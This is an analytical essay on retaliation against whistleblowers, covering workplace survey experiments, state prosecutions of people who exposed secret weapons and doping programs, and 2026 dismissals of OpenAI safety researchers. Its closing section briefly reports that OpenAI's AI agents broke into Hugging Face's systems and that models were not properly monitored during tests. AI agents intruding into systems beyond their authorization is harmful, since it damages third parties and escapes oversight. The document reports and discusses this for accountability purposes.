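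They used this method to estimate that 5.7% of the workers in the garbled groups had complained of physical harassment. The arithmetic for inspections then gives about a 23% chance that any one such complaint on file was real. This uncertainty protects the worker, but it also means the company can't fairly dismiss a supervisor over one complaint.

Boudreau and colleagues also tried two other ways of making workers feel safer. With some workers, the interviewer first chatted about family and hobbies. With others, the interviewer didn't ask for the name of their supervisor or team, which should have made a leaked answer harder to trace. Neither measure significantly increased complaints. Perhaps leaving out the team name did little to reassure workers because the interviewer already had their phone numbers.

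The experiment supports one step in the intimidation model, namely that people report more when a complaint on file doesn't prove that they made it. It doesn't measure retaliation, and the workers could only imagine leaks of individual answers. Boudreau and colleagues also assume that nobody made a false complaint. In laboratory experiments on the same method, Chassang and Zehnder (2019), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, found that false accusations caused a small but persistent error. Small errors matter more when the true rate is low, but false complaints would have to be common to account for a near-quadrupling of complaints.

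Chassang and Zehnder also tested an older method, which leaves the randomness to the respondent. She might roll a die in private, answer "yes" if it lands on one or two, and tell the truth otherwise. In theory this fails, because a frightened employee can say "no" whatever the die shows, and if everyone does that, a "yes" again exposes the person who gives it. The method worked much better in the laboratory than the theory predicted, but in further experiments, players who could learn from other people's results came to behave as predicted. This suggests that an authority should create the cover itself, for example through random inspections, and not rely on frightened people to create it for one another.

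According to its registration, a larger trial, *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, compares higher and lower rates of automatic complaints at several Bangladeshi factories that supply one international clothing company. The listed end date is March 2026. If the theory is right, the higher rate should produce more real complaints.

### Silence and lone witnesses

In the intimidation model, a threat that works prevents reports, so there is no retaliation for a survey to count. Suppose 100 people see wrongdoing at each of two factories. At the first, 40 report it and eight are punished. At the second, people fear the manager so much that only two report him, and one is punished. The second factory has fewer reprisals, but a person who reports there faces a 50% risk of punishment, compared with 20% at the first. A survey that counted victims would make the second factory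 look safer for reporters, and one that calculated a rate would have to base the second factory's rate on only two people.

This is another reason to expect surveys to understate the danger of accusing powerful people. Boudreau and colleagues similarly suggest that reporting may be most suppressed in workplaces where harassment is worst. They cite a separate survey of Bangladeshi garment workers in which 20% said they had witnessed physical harassment but only 1% said they had experienced it. They also cite Dahl and Knepper (2021), who found evidence that American employers use the threat of firing to stop workers from reporting sexual harassment.

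Authorities often wait for a second complaint before they act, partly to avoid choosing between one person's word and another's. In the garment factories, waiting for a second complaint would have missed most cases. About a quarter of the teams had at least one worker who said a supervisor had physically harassed her or him, but only 14% of those teams had a second such worker.

Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, model how a court can do harm by adding up the accusations against someone to decide whether he has committed at least one offense. When conviction brings severe punishment and witnesses risk retaliation, their reports become almost uninformative, and offenses are frequent even though the punishment was meant to deter them. This happens because offenders act in a way that makes one witness less likely to have seen an offense if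 another has. A witness might then expect nobody to back her up and keep quiet.

### What groups do to people who report or object

In the garment study, nobody could punish the people who complained. In *Nobody likes a rat*, Reuben and Stephenson (2013) ran an experiment in which group members could lie for personal gain and others could report them, which led to a penalty for the liar. When the groups were fixed, enough people reported lies to make lying unprofitable. When groups could choose their members, they generally shunned people who had reported lies, and even groups in which nobody lied did this.

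The theory of power and dependence does not easily explain this last result. A group of liars has a reason to keep out someone who will report them, but an honest group should lose nothing by admitting her and might gain some protection against future liars. Its members may dislike informers, or they may worry that she will report them by mistake. Either way, people who had no part in the wrongdoing may also avoid a whistleblower. Reuben and Stephenson also found that shunning helps dishonest groups to form, because it removes the people who would have reported the lies.

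Kundro and Rothbard tested whether the objector's power matters. Popovich (2022) describes one of their four studies in *Research Points to Gender Disparities in Whistleblower Retaliation*. In that study, 451 participants worked on a group project over chat. The experimenters added a fake member, called either Kevin or Kate, who raised a moral objection to the task in identical words under either name. The objection usually concerned a gray area, not a clear breach of law or ethics.

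Kate received more hostile replies than Kevin. One participant told her, "You are a petulant little child." A powerful position helped protect Kevin but not Kate. Across the four studies, both men and women retaliated more against powerful women who objected than against men of similar rank.

Rehg and colleagues' survey of the US military base also linked power to less retaliation only among men, but other differences between powerful and less powerful employees could explain that result. In the chat experiment, every objector used the same words, so neither the wording nor the seriousness of the complaint can explain the difference between Kevin and Kate. The two studies suggest that the theory's prediction of less retaliation against powerful people holds better for men than for women.

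Kundro and Rothbard attribute the difference to how people judge self-control. When the objector presented the complaint as concern for the company, participants retaliated less, and the gaps between men and women and between ranks disappeared. An employee who reports a colleague's theft can easily present it that way. This would be harder for someone reporting a practice that the company's leaders ordered, since the leaders have already decided that it serves the company.

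The chat experiment varied the objector's power, not the wrongdoer's, so it doesn't test whether accusing a powerful person is more dangerous. It also doesn't show how the group would have reacted if Kevin and Kate had taken their objections to an outsider, because they raised them with the group.

The stakes were low in both experiments. Participants could insult an objector or leave a reporter out of a group, which are among the mildest forms of retaliation, but no researcher could let them end someone's career. People who meet for a single session don't depend on one another for next year's appraisal, and a participant caught lying in a game doesn't face prison. A real wrongdoer has much more to lose and so a stronger motive to punish. On the other hand, insulting a stranger in a chat carries no risk, whereas a manager who insults an employee might face a complaint. Experiments like these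 can help show what provokes mild retaliation, but they can't establish how often retaliation happens at work or what makes it severe.

### Willingness to report a superior

Many more experiments measure people's willingness to report somebody. *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022) pooled 22 of them, with 4,316 participants in total. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran had found, surprisingly, that people were more willing to report wrongdoers who were closer to them. Batolas and colleagues suspected that this result mixed up two kinds of closeness, friendship and similar rank.

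As predicted, people were less willing to report a friend than someone they weren't close to, but more willing to report a peer than a superior. The result for rank comes from seven experiments with 1,378 participants, in which average willingness was 0.34 standard deviations higher for peers than for superiors. If willingness follows a bell curve, the average person asked about a peer was more willing to report than about 63% of those asked about a superior. Friendship had a somewhat larger effect, lowering willingness by 0.46 standard deviations.

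The results for rank also varied no more between experiments than they would by chance. In most of these experiments, participants read a story about wrongdoing and said how likely they would be to report it. In one story, for example, an auditor sees somebody throw away an audit partner's review notes.

These experiments measure intentions to report, so they don't show whether powerful wrongdoers retaliate more. People may avoid reporting a superior because they fear retaliation, but also because they defer to authority or expect the organization to protect its senior staff whatever is reported. Batolas and colleagues state that people who report high-ranking wrongdoers are more likely to suffer retaliation, but they take this from earlier studies and don't test it themselves.

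Expectations also matter for external reports. In the doctoral thesis *An Integrated and Empirically Tested Social Psychological Model of Whistleblowing*, Anvari (2018) distinguished two kinds of power that a potential whistleblower might feel she has: influence within her own group, and power she can borrow from an outside body. The second depends on how strong that body is, whether it would support her and whether she knows how to use it. Among people already motivated to act, the first kind predicted whether they would speak up within the group, and the second predicted whether they would report outside it. So a strong regulator may attract reports because people believe it can help them, whether or not it can protect them afterwards.

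Such beliefs can be badly wrong, as the Australian whistleblowers' expectations of their managers were. People who only read a story in an experiment have even less information on which to base their beliefs.

Better evidence on actual harm would come from following people's jobs and pay after they report, which doesn't require guessing a manager's motives. VoxDev, a website that summarizes research on development economics, describes a 2023 study by Adams-Prassl and others that took this approach. People who reported violence by a co-worker suffered large falls in employment and earnings that lasted at least five years. But many of them had presumably been victims of the violence, which could have driven them out of work even without retaliation. To isolate the effect of reporting, researchers would need to compare them with victims of similar violence who didn't report it, and those people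 are hard to find because there is no report to identify them.

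## People who exposed their own state's forbidden programs

No survey covers people who reveal that their own government is breaking an international obligation. There are few of them, some live in hiding, and their governments have no interest in studying what happened to them. The evidence consists of individual cases, most of them about secret weapons programs. There are too few cases to estimate a rate of retaliation, but they show what a state can do that an employer can't, and a few are similar enough to compare.

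### Two men, one article

On 12 March 1929 the Berlin weekly *Die Weltbühne* published an article on German aviation that described two flying units the armed forces ran under civilian names. Article 198 of the Treaty of Versailles, the peace treaty Germany signed after the First World War, allowed the country no military or naval air force. According to BGH (1992), a decision in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice looked back at the case, one unit passed as a section of the airline Lufthansa and the other as a test department of the aircraft maker Albatros. Each had 30 to 40 aircraft, some of which were abroad at times.

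Walter Kreiser, an aircraft designer and journalist, wrote the article under a pseudonym, and Carl von Ossietzky edited the weekly. Neither belonged to the armed forces, so they fall outside the usual definition of a whistleblower. *The Importance of Whistleblowing in the IAEA Safeguards System* (Deiseroth, 2012) nevertheless counts Ossietzky among the most famous examples of citizens who reported a breach of a disarmament treaty. The army had told the civilian government about its secret programs in 1926, and the government had approved the breach and cooperated with the programs since.

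A criminal complaint followed in August 1929. The foreign ministry resisted a trial because it would draw attention to the breach when Germany was about to negotiate at a disarmament conference. Prosecutors did not bring charges until March 1931. That November the Reichsgericht, Germany's highest court, sentenced both men to 18 months in prison for betraying military secrets.

Up to that point the state had treated Kreiser and Ossietzky alike. Eight days later Kreiser fled to France, where he kept writing about the German army. The Nazi government took away his citizenship in 1934, and he later moved to Brazil, where he died in 1958. Ossietzky stayed and served 227 days in prison before a Christmas amnesty freed him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *After 50 Years' Silence, Credit Is Due Nobel Peace Laureate*, friends urged him to go abroad, but he went back to his paper and to attacking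 the Nazis. Police arrested him on the night of the Reichstag fire in February 1933, a few weeks after Hitler took power. Guards in the concentration camps ruined his health, and he died in a Berlin hospital in May 1938.

Leaving the country kept Kreiser out of prison and may well have saved his life. But Ossietzky's worst treatment came after the government had changed and he had spent two more months in open opposition, and the Nazis would probably have arrested him even if he had never printed the article. Only his earlier seven and a half months in prison were clearly a reprisal for it.

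### When the report itself is the crime

A state with a secrecy law can punish a whistleblower for the report itself, because the law makes the report an offense, whereas a manager usually has to give some other reason, such as lateness. The Reichsgericht convicted the two men under an espionage law of 1914. It held that nobody had a right to denounce breaches of international law in public, and that every citizen owed loyalty to his own country. Anyone who wanted the law enforced could apply only to the responsible German authorities.

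Those authorities were running the program. According to the article, a member of parliament named Krüger had already asked about one of the units, and the defense minister had that unit renamed and moved to the other side of the airfield in case he asked again.

The employees in Modesitt's court cases mostly lost because they couldn't show that their reports had caused the punishment. In a secrecy trial, by contrast, that link is not in doubt, because the accused is charged with making the report. Being right doesn't help the accused much either, since only a true report can reveal a secret. In 1931 a defense ministry expert confirmed on oath that both units were disguised military ones, and the court used his evidence to convict. Ossietzky's daughter, who later applied for a retrial, argued that German ordinances of 1926 had made building military aircraft a crime punishable by up to three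 months in prison. If she was right, her father's sentence for exposing the program was six times the maximum for helping to build it.

The accused can still argue that the information was no longer secret. In 1931 the defense wanted to prove that foreign governments already knew it, but the court refused to hear any of its 19 witnesses and shut out the press and public. Six decades later the defendant's daughter tried to reopen the case and offered the opinions of two historians on the same point. The BGH turned her down in December 1992. The judges held that she had to show that foreign governments had known the exact facts for which he was convicted, not just that Germany was rearming. The only relevant French intelligence report the historians could cite was dated six days after the article. The judges also could not reopen a case merely because an earlier court had misapplied the law.

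Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed Novichok, a group of nerve agents. His department took measurements outside the weapons plants to make sure foreign spies couldn't detect traces of production, and he found poisons at 80 times the safe limit. According to *Post Soviet Sakharovs* (2016), the scientists who became dissidents over Novichok first tried to work quietly within the system, but they were not free to go over their superiors' heads. Some of the information appeared in a newspaper in September 1991. Mirzayanov lost his job in February 1992 after speaking out, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. In September 1992, he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, published a fuller article in *Moscow News*.

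The security service arrested both men in October 1992. Disclosing state secrets carried a sentence of two to five years, according to The Moscow Times' *Unwelcome Return of State Secrets*. Officers let Fyodorov go the same day but held Mirzayanov for 12 days in Lefortovo, a former KGB prison. Prosecutors then relied on a secret decree from March 1993, which *Post Soviet Sakharovs* describes as retroactive because the article had come out six months earlier. The trial took place behind closed doors in January 1994. Mirzayanov refused to attend, calling it a Stalinist farce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Whistle-Blower Calls Closed Trial 'a Crime'* (1994), and the authorities jailed him again. They released him on 22 February, and the acting prosecutor general closed the case on 11 March on the grounds that there had been no offense, according to Iofe Center's *Mirzayanov Vil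 Sultanovich*. The article had not revealed any test sites, and all the formulas and substances in it had already appeared in the Soviet press.

A court later awarded Mirzayanov 30 million rubles, about $15,500, according to The Moscow Times' *Landmark Court Case Won by Mirzayanov*. The prosecutor's office was to pay two thirds, his old institute the rest, and the counterintelligence service nothing. The Moscow Times' *Court Overturns Award for Mirzayanov* reports that he then lost the award.

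### Does it matter whether there was a treaty?

Mirzayanov may not have exposed a treaty breach. Khripunov and Parshall (1999) note that states began signing the convention that bans chemical weapons only in January 1993, that it took effect in April 1997, and that an earlier agreement between Washington and Moscow never came into force. The Iofe Center nonetheless describes his article as accusing the leadership of violating the convention. In 1992 Russia was telling other countries that it had stopped making chemical weapons when it was still developing them. That was a serious lie to its negotiating partners, but it's hard to name a binding ban on development that Russia broke.

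Whether a program was lawful made little difference to the prosecutors, because secrecy law protects both kinds. The clearest example is the case of Mordechai Vanunu, who worked for about nine years as a technician at Israel's nuclear complex near Dimona and in 1986 took his photographs of it to the *Sunday Times* in London. Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its weapons program did not violate that treaty. An Israeli agent lured Vanunu from London to Rome, where others seized him and shipped him to Israel. A court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years for treason and espionage. He served the full term, more than 11 years of it in solitary confinement, and after his release in 2004 the government still barred him from leaving the country.

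A treaty could give a person like Vanunu a defense, but only if national courts applied it in place of the secrecy law. Deiseroth describes a 1997 draft treaty that would have provided such a defense for people who reported nuclear weapons violations. It would have made reporting a duty that overrides national security laws and employment contracts, and barred states from arresting or prosecuting anyone who reported in good faith. The draft never became a treaty, so no state has had to honor those clauses. The physicist Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, wanted such a duty written into national law as well, so that reporting one's own country to an international body would no longer be treason. He accepted that this went against traditional loyalties and would take a lot of public education.

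Prosecuting a whistleblower has a drawback for the state, because it confirms the report. The German foreign ministry foresaw this in 1929, and foreign newspapers commented after the verdict that the court had drawn more attention to the secret air force than the article had. In Mirzayanov's case, scientists who gave expert evidence for the security service stated that his institute had produced the chemical agents. A government that thinks nobody will believe the story may do better to ignore it.

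### People who left first

Vladimir Pasechnik avoided a trial by leaving the Soviet Union before he told anyone about its germ weapons program. The country was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned the development of such weapons since 1975. Pasechnik ran an institute in Leningrad with about 400 staff, part of a large network of supposedly civilian laboratories called Biopreparat. The institute's scientists made a form of plague that resisted antibiotics and could survive in an aerosol. In 1989 the authorities rewarded him with his first trip abroad, to sign an equipment contract in Toulouse. He went to the British embassy in Paris instead. Britain took him in but didn't allow him to speak publicly until 1993. He died of a stroke in Wiltshire in 2001. One of his sons said he had always expected the KGB to deal with him.

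Hussein Kamel also left his country before exposing its programs, but he later went back. He was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run Iraq's weapons industries. After the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 obliged Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons, its long-range missiles and its nuclear weapons work. Kamel helped to conceal some of this from the inspectors. In August 1995, after a feud within the ruling family, he fled to Jordan with his brother and their wives, and King Hussein gave them shelter. Iraqi officials had to assume he would tell Rolf Ekéus, the head of the UN inspectors, about the hidden programs. Before he did, they led Ekéus to a chicken farm full of documents and blamed Kamel for hiding them.

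Six months later, unhappy in exile, Kamel accepted a promise of a pardon and went home. Within days, gunmen from his own clan killed him, his brother and their father. The government presented the killings as a matter of family honor.

The Russian doping cases involved sport rather than weapons, but the wrongdoer was again a state with an international obligation, in this case under a UNESCO convention against doping in sport. Vitaly Stepanov worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, and his wife Yuliya was a runner who had taken banned drugs under the doping system. From 2010 Vitaly wrote repeatedly to the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which at the time had no power to investigate inside a country. A WADA investigator eventually put the couple in touch with a German television journalist. They left Russia shortly before his film aired in December 2014, and later settled in the United States.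 A Kremlin spokesman called Yuliya a Judas. In 2016 hackers broke into the online account where she had to record her whereabouts, and Olympic officials refused to let her compete in Rio.

Grigory Rodchenkov, the director of Moscow's drug-testing laboratory, flew to the United States in November 2015, after a World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) commission accused him of covering up doping. He then told the *New York Times* that he had swapped athletes' samples at the 2014 Winter Olympics with help from the security service. Richard McLaren, a lawyer who investigated for WADA, found that the sports ministry had directed the scheme, though the Russian government denied it. Russia brought criminal charges against Rodchenkov in his absence, and he has lived in hiding under American protection.

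Pasechnik, Kamel and Rodchenkov had all run part of what they exposed, which is why they knew so much and presumably why other governments were willing to take them in. Their involvement also gave their own governments an easy reply. Iraq could blame Kamel for the concealment, and Russia could treat Rodchenkov as a corrupt official trying to save himself. Such people may also fear punishment from those they report to. The 1997 draft treaty allowed for this by letting people escape punishment, depending on how grave the violation was, if they confessed before the treaty body heard of it from another source.

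In each case, the protection came from a state. UN inspectors could interview Kamel but couldn't house him. WADA couldn't investigate what Stepanov told it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has published a procedure for whistleblowers, but Deiseroth points out that it covers only fraud, corruption and similar misconduct in the agency's own programs. Rotblat's plan would have made reporters easier to identify, because he wanted the treaty body to guard against hoaxes by ignoring anonymous reports and checking each reporter's good faith before acting.

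### The cases side by side

| Person | Wrongdoer's power | State approval | Recipient | Location after disclosure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreiser | Army command | Yes | The press | Mainly Germany until the verdict, then France and Brazil | Prison sentence he didn't serve, loss of citizenship |
| Ossietzky | Army command | Yes | The press | Germany | Prison, later concentration camps and death |
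| Pasechnik | Soviet government and military | Yes | British government | Britain | No known attack |
| Mirzayanov | Military and security service | Yes | The press | Russia until 1995, then the US | Loss of job, two spells in jail, charges dropped |
| Kamel | Head of state | Yes | UN inspectors | Jordan, then Iraq | Killed |
| The Stepanovs | Sports ministry and security service | Yes, though Russia denied it | WADA, then the press | Germany, then the US | Exile, abuse, hacking |
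| Rodchenkov | Sports ministry and security service | Yes, though Russia denied it | The press, then WADA | The US | Criminal charges in his absence, life in hiding |
| Vanunu (no treaty) | Israeli government | Yes | The press | Britain and Italy, then Israel after his abduction | 18 years in prison |

The second and third columns hardly vary. Every wrongdoer was powerful and every program had official approval, so these cases can't show whether either feature makes retaliation worse. Testing that would require cases where people exposed a breach that their own leaders had opposed, such as an army unit hiding weapons from its government. These cases can't test the claim about external reports either, because every recipient was an outsider. Mirzayanov and his colleagues had tried internal routes, but there is no comparison group of people who reported only internally. If a state punished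 such people quietly, outsiders wouldn't know about them.

The outcomes range from a quiet life in Wiltshire to the massacre of a family. They might differ because of where the person was, what kind of government it was, how much publicity there was, and whether the government changed.

Location fits the outcomes best. Four of the eight whistleblowers (counting the Stepanovs as one) ended up within reach of the state they had exposed, and the state jailed or killed all four. The other four stayed out of reach, and none went to prison. If being within reach had no bearing on the outcome, a split this clean would occur by chance once in 70 times.

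That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A state can't imprison someone it can't reach, so part of the pattern is true by definition. A person's final location is also partly an outcome, since Vanunu gave his interviews in London and was only later in Israeli custody. It's fairer to sort the cases by where people were when they made their disclosures. Kreiser, Ossietzky and Mirzayanov were at home, and the authorities prosecuted all three. The other five were abroad or leaving the country, but Kamel and Vanunu still suffered two of the worst fates in the table.

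Leaving therefore seems to limit how severe retaliation gets without removing the wish to retaliate. Kreiser lost his citizenship, and Russia charged Rodchenkov after he had left. How well exile protects someone also depends on the host country. Pasechnik walked into an embassy and had a government's support from the first day, whereas Vanunu had only a newspaper's. Even a strong host can't guarantee safety. Sergei Skripal, a Russian officer who had spied for Britain, was poisoned in Salisbury, England, in 2018 with one of the Novichok agents that Mirzayanov had exposed, though he survived.

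### Courts, foreign pressure and new governments

The type of government made less difference than one might expect. Germany in 1931 was still a republic with elections, and Israel is a democracy, yet both prosecuted, and Israel imposed the longest prison sentence in the table. But courts do limit the punishment somewhat. Ossietzky had a lawyer, a fixed term and an amnesty, and he conceded after the verdict that the republic had at least kept up the decorum of legal procedure. He predicted that under Nazi rule, traitors like Kreiser and himself would be shot without a fuss. Kamel had a pardon from a ruler who answered to no court, and he was killed three days after returning to Iraq.

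Publicity helped only some of these people. The American government protested Mirzayanov's prosecution, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Trial of Scientist Raises Doubts About Russian Freedoms* reported that the State Department had asked several times for international observers at the trial. The trial opened days before President Clinton was due in Moscow. Russia's foreign minister then said that President Yeltsin was eager for the case to end, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Arms Whistle-Blower Cleared* (1994). The Congressional Record (1994) shows that a senator linked the questions Mirzayanov had raised to whether the Senate would ratify the chemical weapons convention.

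Ossietzky's supporters were at least as energetic. Over two years they and others sent the Norwegian Nobel Committee more than 500 letters nominating him for the Peace Prize, according to the Nobel Prize's *Carl von Ossietzky*. The City of Oldenburg's *Biography of Carl von Ossietzky* credits this attention with getting him moved from the camp to a police hospital in May 1936. The committee gave him the prize that November. The government formally released him but kept him under constant surveillance, and he was already too ill to recover.

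Near and Miceli's idea of dependence explains the difference better than the amount of publicity does. Yeltsin needed American goodwill, and the prosecution of one chemist was making it harder to get. Hitler, who needed nothing from the Nobel Committee, forbade Ossietzky to travel to Oslo and declared that no German could accept a Nobel Prize in future. His government cared a little about its image, so foreign attention got Ossietzky better medical care, but not his freedom. Pasechnik was safe for more than three years with no publicity.

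A change of government can greatly improve or worsen a whistleblower's position. Ossietzky would have been free in 1933 if the republic had survived. Mirzayanov benefited from the fall of the Soviet Union, since the turmoil of 1991 seems to have delayed his arrest, and an earlier Soviet court would hardly have let him off. But the people he had embarrassed remained in place. *Post Soviet Sakharovs* describes the former KGB and the military-industrial complex as states within the state, and they brought the case against him under a president who called himself a democrat. This factor is of little use to someone deciding whether to speak, because nobody can know who will govern in two years.

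Fyodorov's case suggests a fifth factor that the table leaves out, which is whether the person had access to the program. He signed the same article as Mirzayanov, in the same country and with the same publicity, but the security service held him for only one day, probably because he worked at an institute of the Academy of Sciences and had never had access to the program. A state can more easily accuse an insider of betraying its trust, and it has more reason to make an example of him because it wants to frighten his former colleagues.

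### Relatives who stay behind

A state can punish a whistleblower's family in ways an employer seldom can, such as refusing passports, dismissing relatives from public jobs, or taking them into custody. Rodchenkov's wife and children stayed in Russia when he left. Kamel brought his wife and children out with him, and they survived, but his father did not. Mirzayanov had two young children when he was jailed in Lefortovo, so even an ordinary arrest punished his children too.

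Relatives at home also give a state some hold over people abroad, even if it never makes a threat. A scientist who could walk into an embassy on a business trip may come home instead because her parents can't leave. Such decisions reduce the number of reports but don't appear in any list of victims, much like the successful threats in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model.

Rotblat quotes an early disarmament proposal by Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, two American lawyers who wanted to rewrite the UN Charter. It would have given asylum to people who reported violations "and their families", and forbidden states to penalize reporters directly or indirectly. The asylum clause in the 1997 draft, as Deiseroth quotes it, mentions only the person who reports. Even under the earlier proposal, asylum would have helped only relatives who could get across the border.

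### Who becomes famous

Everyone in the table is famous, so they are a poor sample of people who exposed such programs. Workplace studies that start from known whistleblowers have a similar flaw, but secrecy makes it worse here because both the state and the whistleblower may want to hide what happened.

Known cases can overstate how often these insiders are punished. Suppose 50 insiders pass evidence to a foreign government, and their own state catches ten and sends eight to prison. If all eight trials make the news and only one of the other 42 writes a memoir, a historian will find nine cases, eight of which (89%) ended in prison, although the true share was 16%. Intelligence services have good reason to keep the successful cases quiet, and Britain kept even Pasechnik out of the newspapers for as long as it found that useful.

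Famous cases can also make the danger look smaller than it was. In the 1920s, German paramilitaries with links to the army murdered people they suspected of betraying secret arms stores. Courts reportedly sentenced pacifists who revealed such stores to 10 to 15 years for treason. Ossietzky, who edited a well-known weekly, got only 18 months. He is remembered partly because he had readers and a Nobel Prize, and the same prominence may have protected him for a while.

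There are milder cases, though one has to look for them:

- Kreiser himself had faced treason proceedings in 1926 over a book on German military policy. Prosecutors dropped them in 1928.
- Fyodorov went home after a day. In 1994 he was still publishing on the subject, in a report available from FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, which argued that Russian law didn't allow officials to classify ecological information.
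- Kanatzhan Alibekov, the deputy head of Biopreparat, and Sergei Popov, a senior scientist in the program, both defected in 1992 and made new careers in the United States.
- Alexander Nikitin, a former Russian submarine officer, helped a Norwegian group to write about nuclear hazards in the Northern Fleet. The security service arrested him for treason in 1996, but he won a full acquittal in 2000. (He exposed a danger and not a treaty breach.)
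- An employee of the British firm Matrix Churchill wrote to the foreign secretary to warn that it was exporting munitions equipment to Iraq. According to Deiseroth, civil servants ignored the letter for years. He calls this a breach of a UN embargo, but the UN imposed its embargo only in August 1990, so earlier exports would have broken British rules.

The Matrix Churchill letter is the easiest kind of case to overlook. Deiseroth mentions no reprisal against its writer, but the letter affected the later prosecution of the firm. A senior minister refused to suppress evidence of what the government had known because he feared the writer might go to the press.

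None of the milder cases involves a person who had secret access, reported a treaty breach by their own state, stayed at home and kept their job. Perhaps nobody has done this, or those who did succeeded by remaining unknown. Biopreparat had between 30,000 and 40,000 staff and had run for 15 years when Pasechnik defected. He, Alibekov and Popov are the best-known insiders to have exposed it, and all three left the country. They make up roughly one in every 10,000 employees, but many of the rest can't have known the purpose of their work. Pasechnik spent about two years believing that he was developing vaccines.

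Rotblat cites a 1958 poll in six democracies in which at least half of those asked, and 84% of the scientists and engineers, said they would report a secret attempt to make nuclear weapons, though they risked nothing by saying so. He conceded that most people expect such reporting to be ineffective in countries with little respect for individual liberty. But he thought it could still work if a treaty gave inspectors permanent offices there, since a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation.

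## What has happened to AI company employees who spoke out

Since 2024, several employees of AI companies have lost their jobs after raising safety concerns. Their employers have either denied any connection or said little publicly, so retaliation is disputed and unproven in these cases.

Only a few dismissals have come to light, though many more people have spoken out. In July 2026 over a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Some weeks later Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI developer Anthropic and publicly warned that AI might wipe out humanity. Neither the letter nor the resignation is evidence of retaliation.

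### Three researchers at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Two of them had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face.

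The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The three researchers had warned colleagues about new designs that could make models more capable but leave less of their reasoning in writing. Many current models write out their reasoning step by step, and OpenAI's researchers used this record to work out what the agents had done at Hugging Face. Balesni posted a link to a proposal against such designs in an internal channel with about two dozen members, including the chief scientist. He says he also discussed a similar proposal with a board member and a senior executive.

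OpenAI had agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, look into the Hugging Face incident. Korbak also complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access.

The researchers also communicated with an outsider, Ryan Greenblatt, who had written the first proposal and whom METR hired to help with its inquiry. Balesni says that OpenAI authorized him to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from what he shared. Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the inquiry, wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

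On 1 September a news site published design details of OpenAI's latest model, and the company began looking for the source. Its security staff named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, where they found that some Signal chats with him were set to delete themselves. A week later OpenAI fired all three. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information, and the researchers deny giving him any.

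OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information and not for raising concerns. What it told each of them is less clear:

- Balesni says the company told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations.
- Korbak says the reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR. He got no details and nothing in writing.
- Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the access itself wasn't the problem.

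ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. The company has also spoken of a "pattern of misconduct", but it hasn't published the details, as The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* notes.

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked the company to promise not to fire people who share safety information, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The representatives also wrote that, months before the Hugging Face incident, two employees warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models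 during tests, and the executives replied that the tests had to move fast. Any estimate of the risk of retaliation at OpenAI would have to include people like these two, whatever happened to them afterwards.

### How to tell a pretext from a reason

Some of the evidence favors OpenAI. It had tolerated blunt public criticism from the same people, and could have acted sooner if it wanted to silence critics. Balesni had posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so. (Both posts appear in thezvi's commentary, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.)

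However, employers with a good reason for firing someone can usually put it in writing. OpenAI may have legal grounds for keeping the details from the public, but those wouldn't normally stop it from telling the researchers themselves.

All three were prominent advocates of safety, which also looks suspicious but is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose one in ten OpenAI employees is outspoken about safety. If the company had picked three employees at random, the chance that all three were outspoken would be one in 1,000. But the investigators were looking for people who had been in touch with an outside safety researcher. If seven in ten of them are outspoken, the chance is about one in three.

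A better test would compare the three with employees who broke the same rules but had never criticized the company. The security team questioned other people too. If some of them had used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, OpenAI's explanation would be harder to believe. The lawmakers asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, but the answer wouldn't provide this comparison.

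The case also complicates the advice to avoid being identified. Disappearing messages protect a whistleblower by leaving less for an employer to find. Here they made the employer more suspicious, and Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited them as a reason for the dismissals. OpenAI says it hadn't approved Signal for work, but using it wasn't the only reason. The internal auditors who reported anonymously fared worse than others once their employers identified them, perhaps for a similar reason.

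### Two other disputed dismissals

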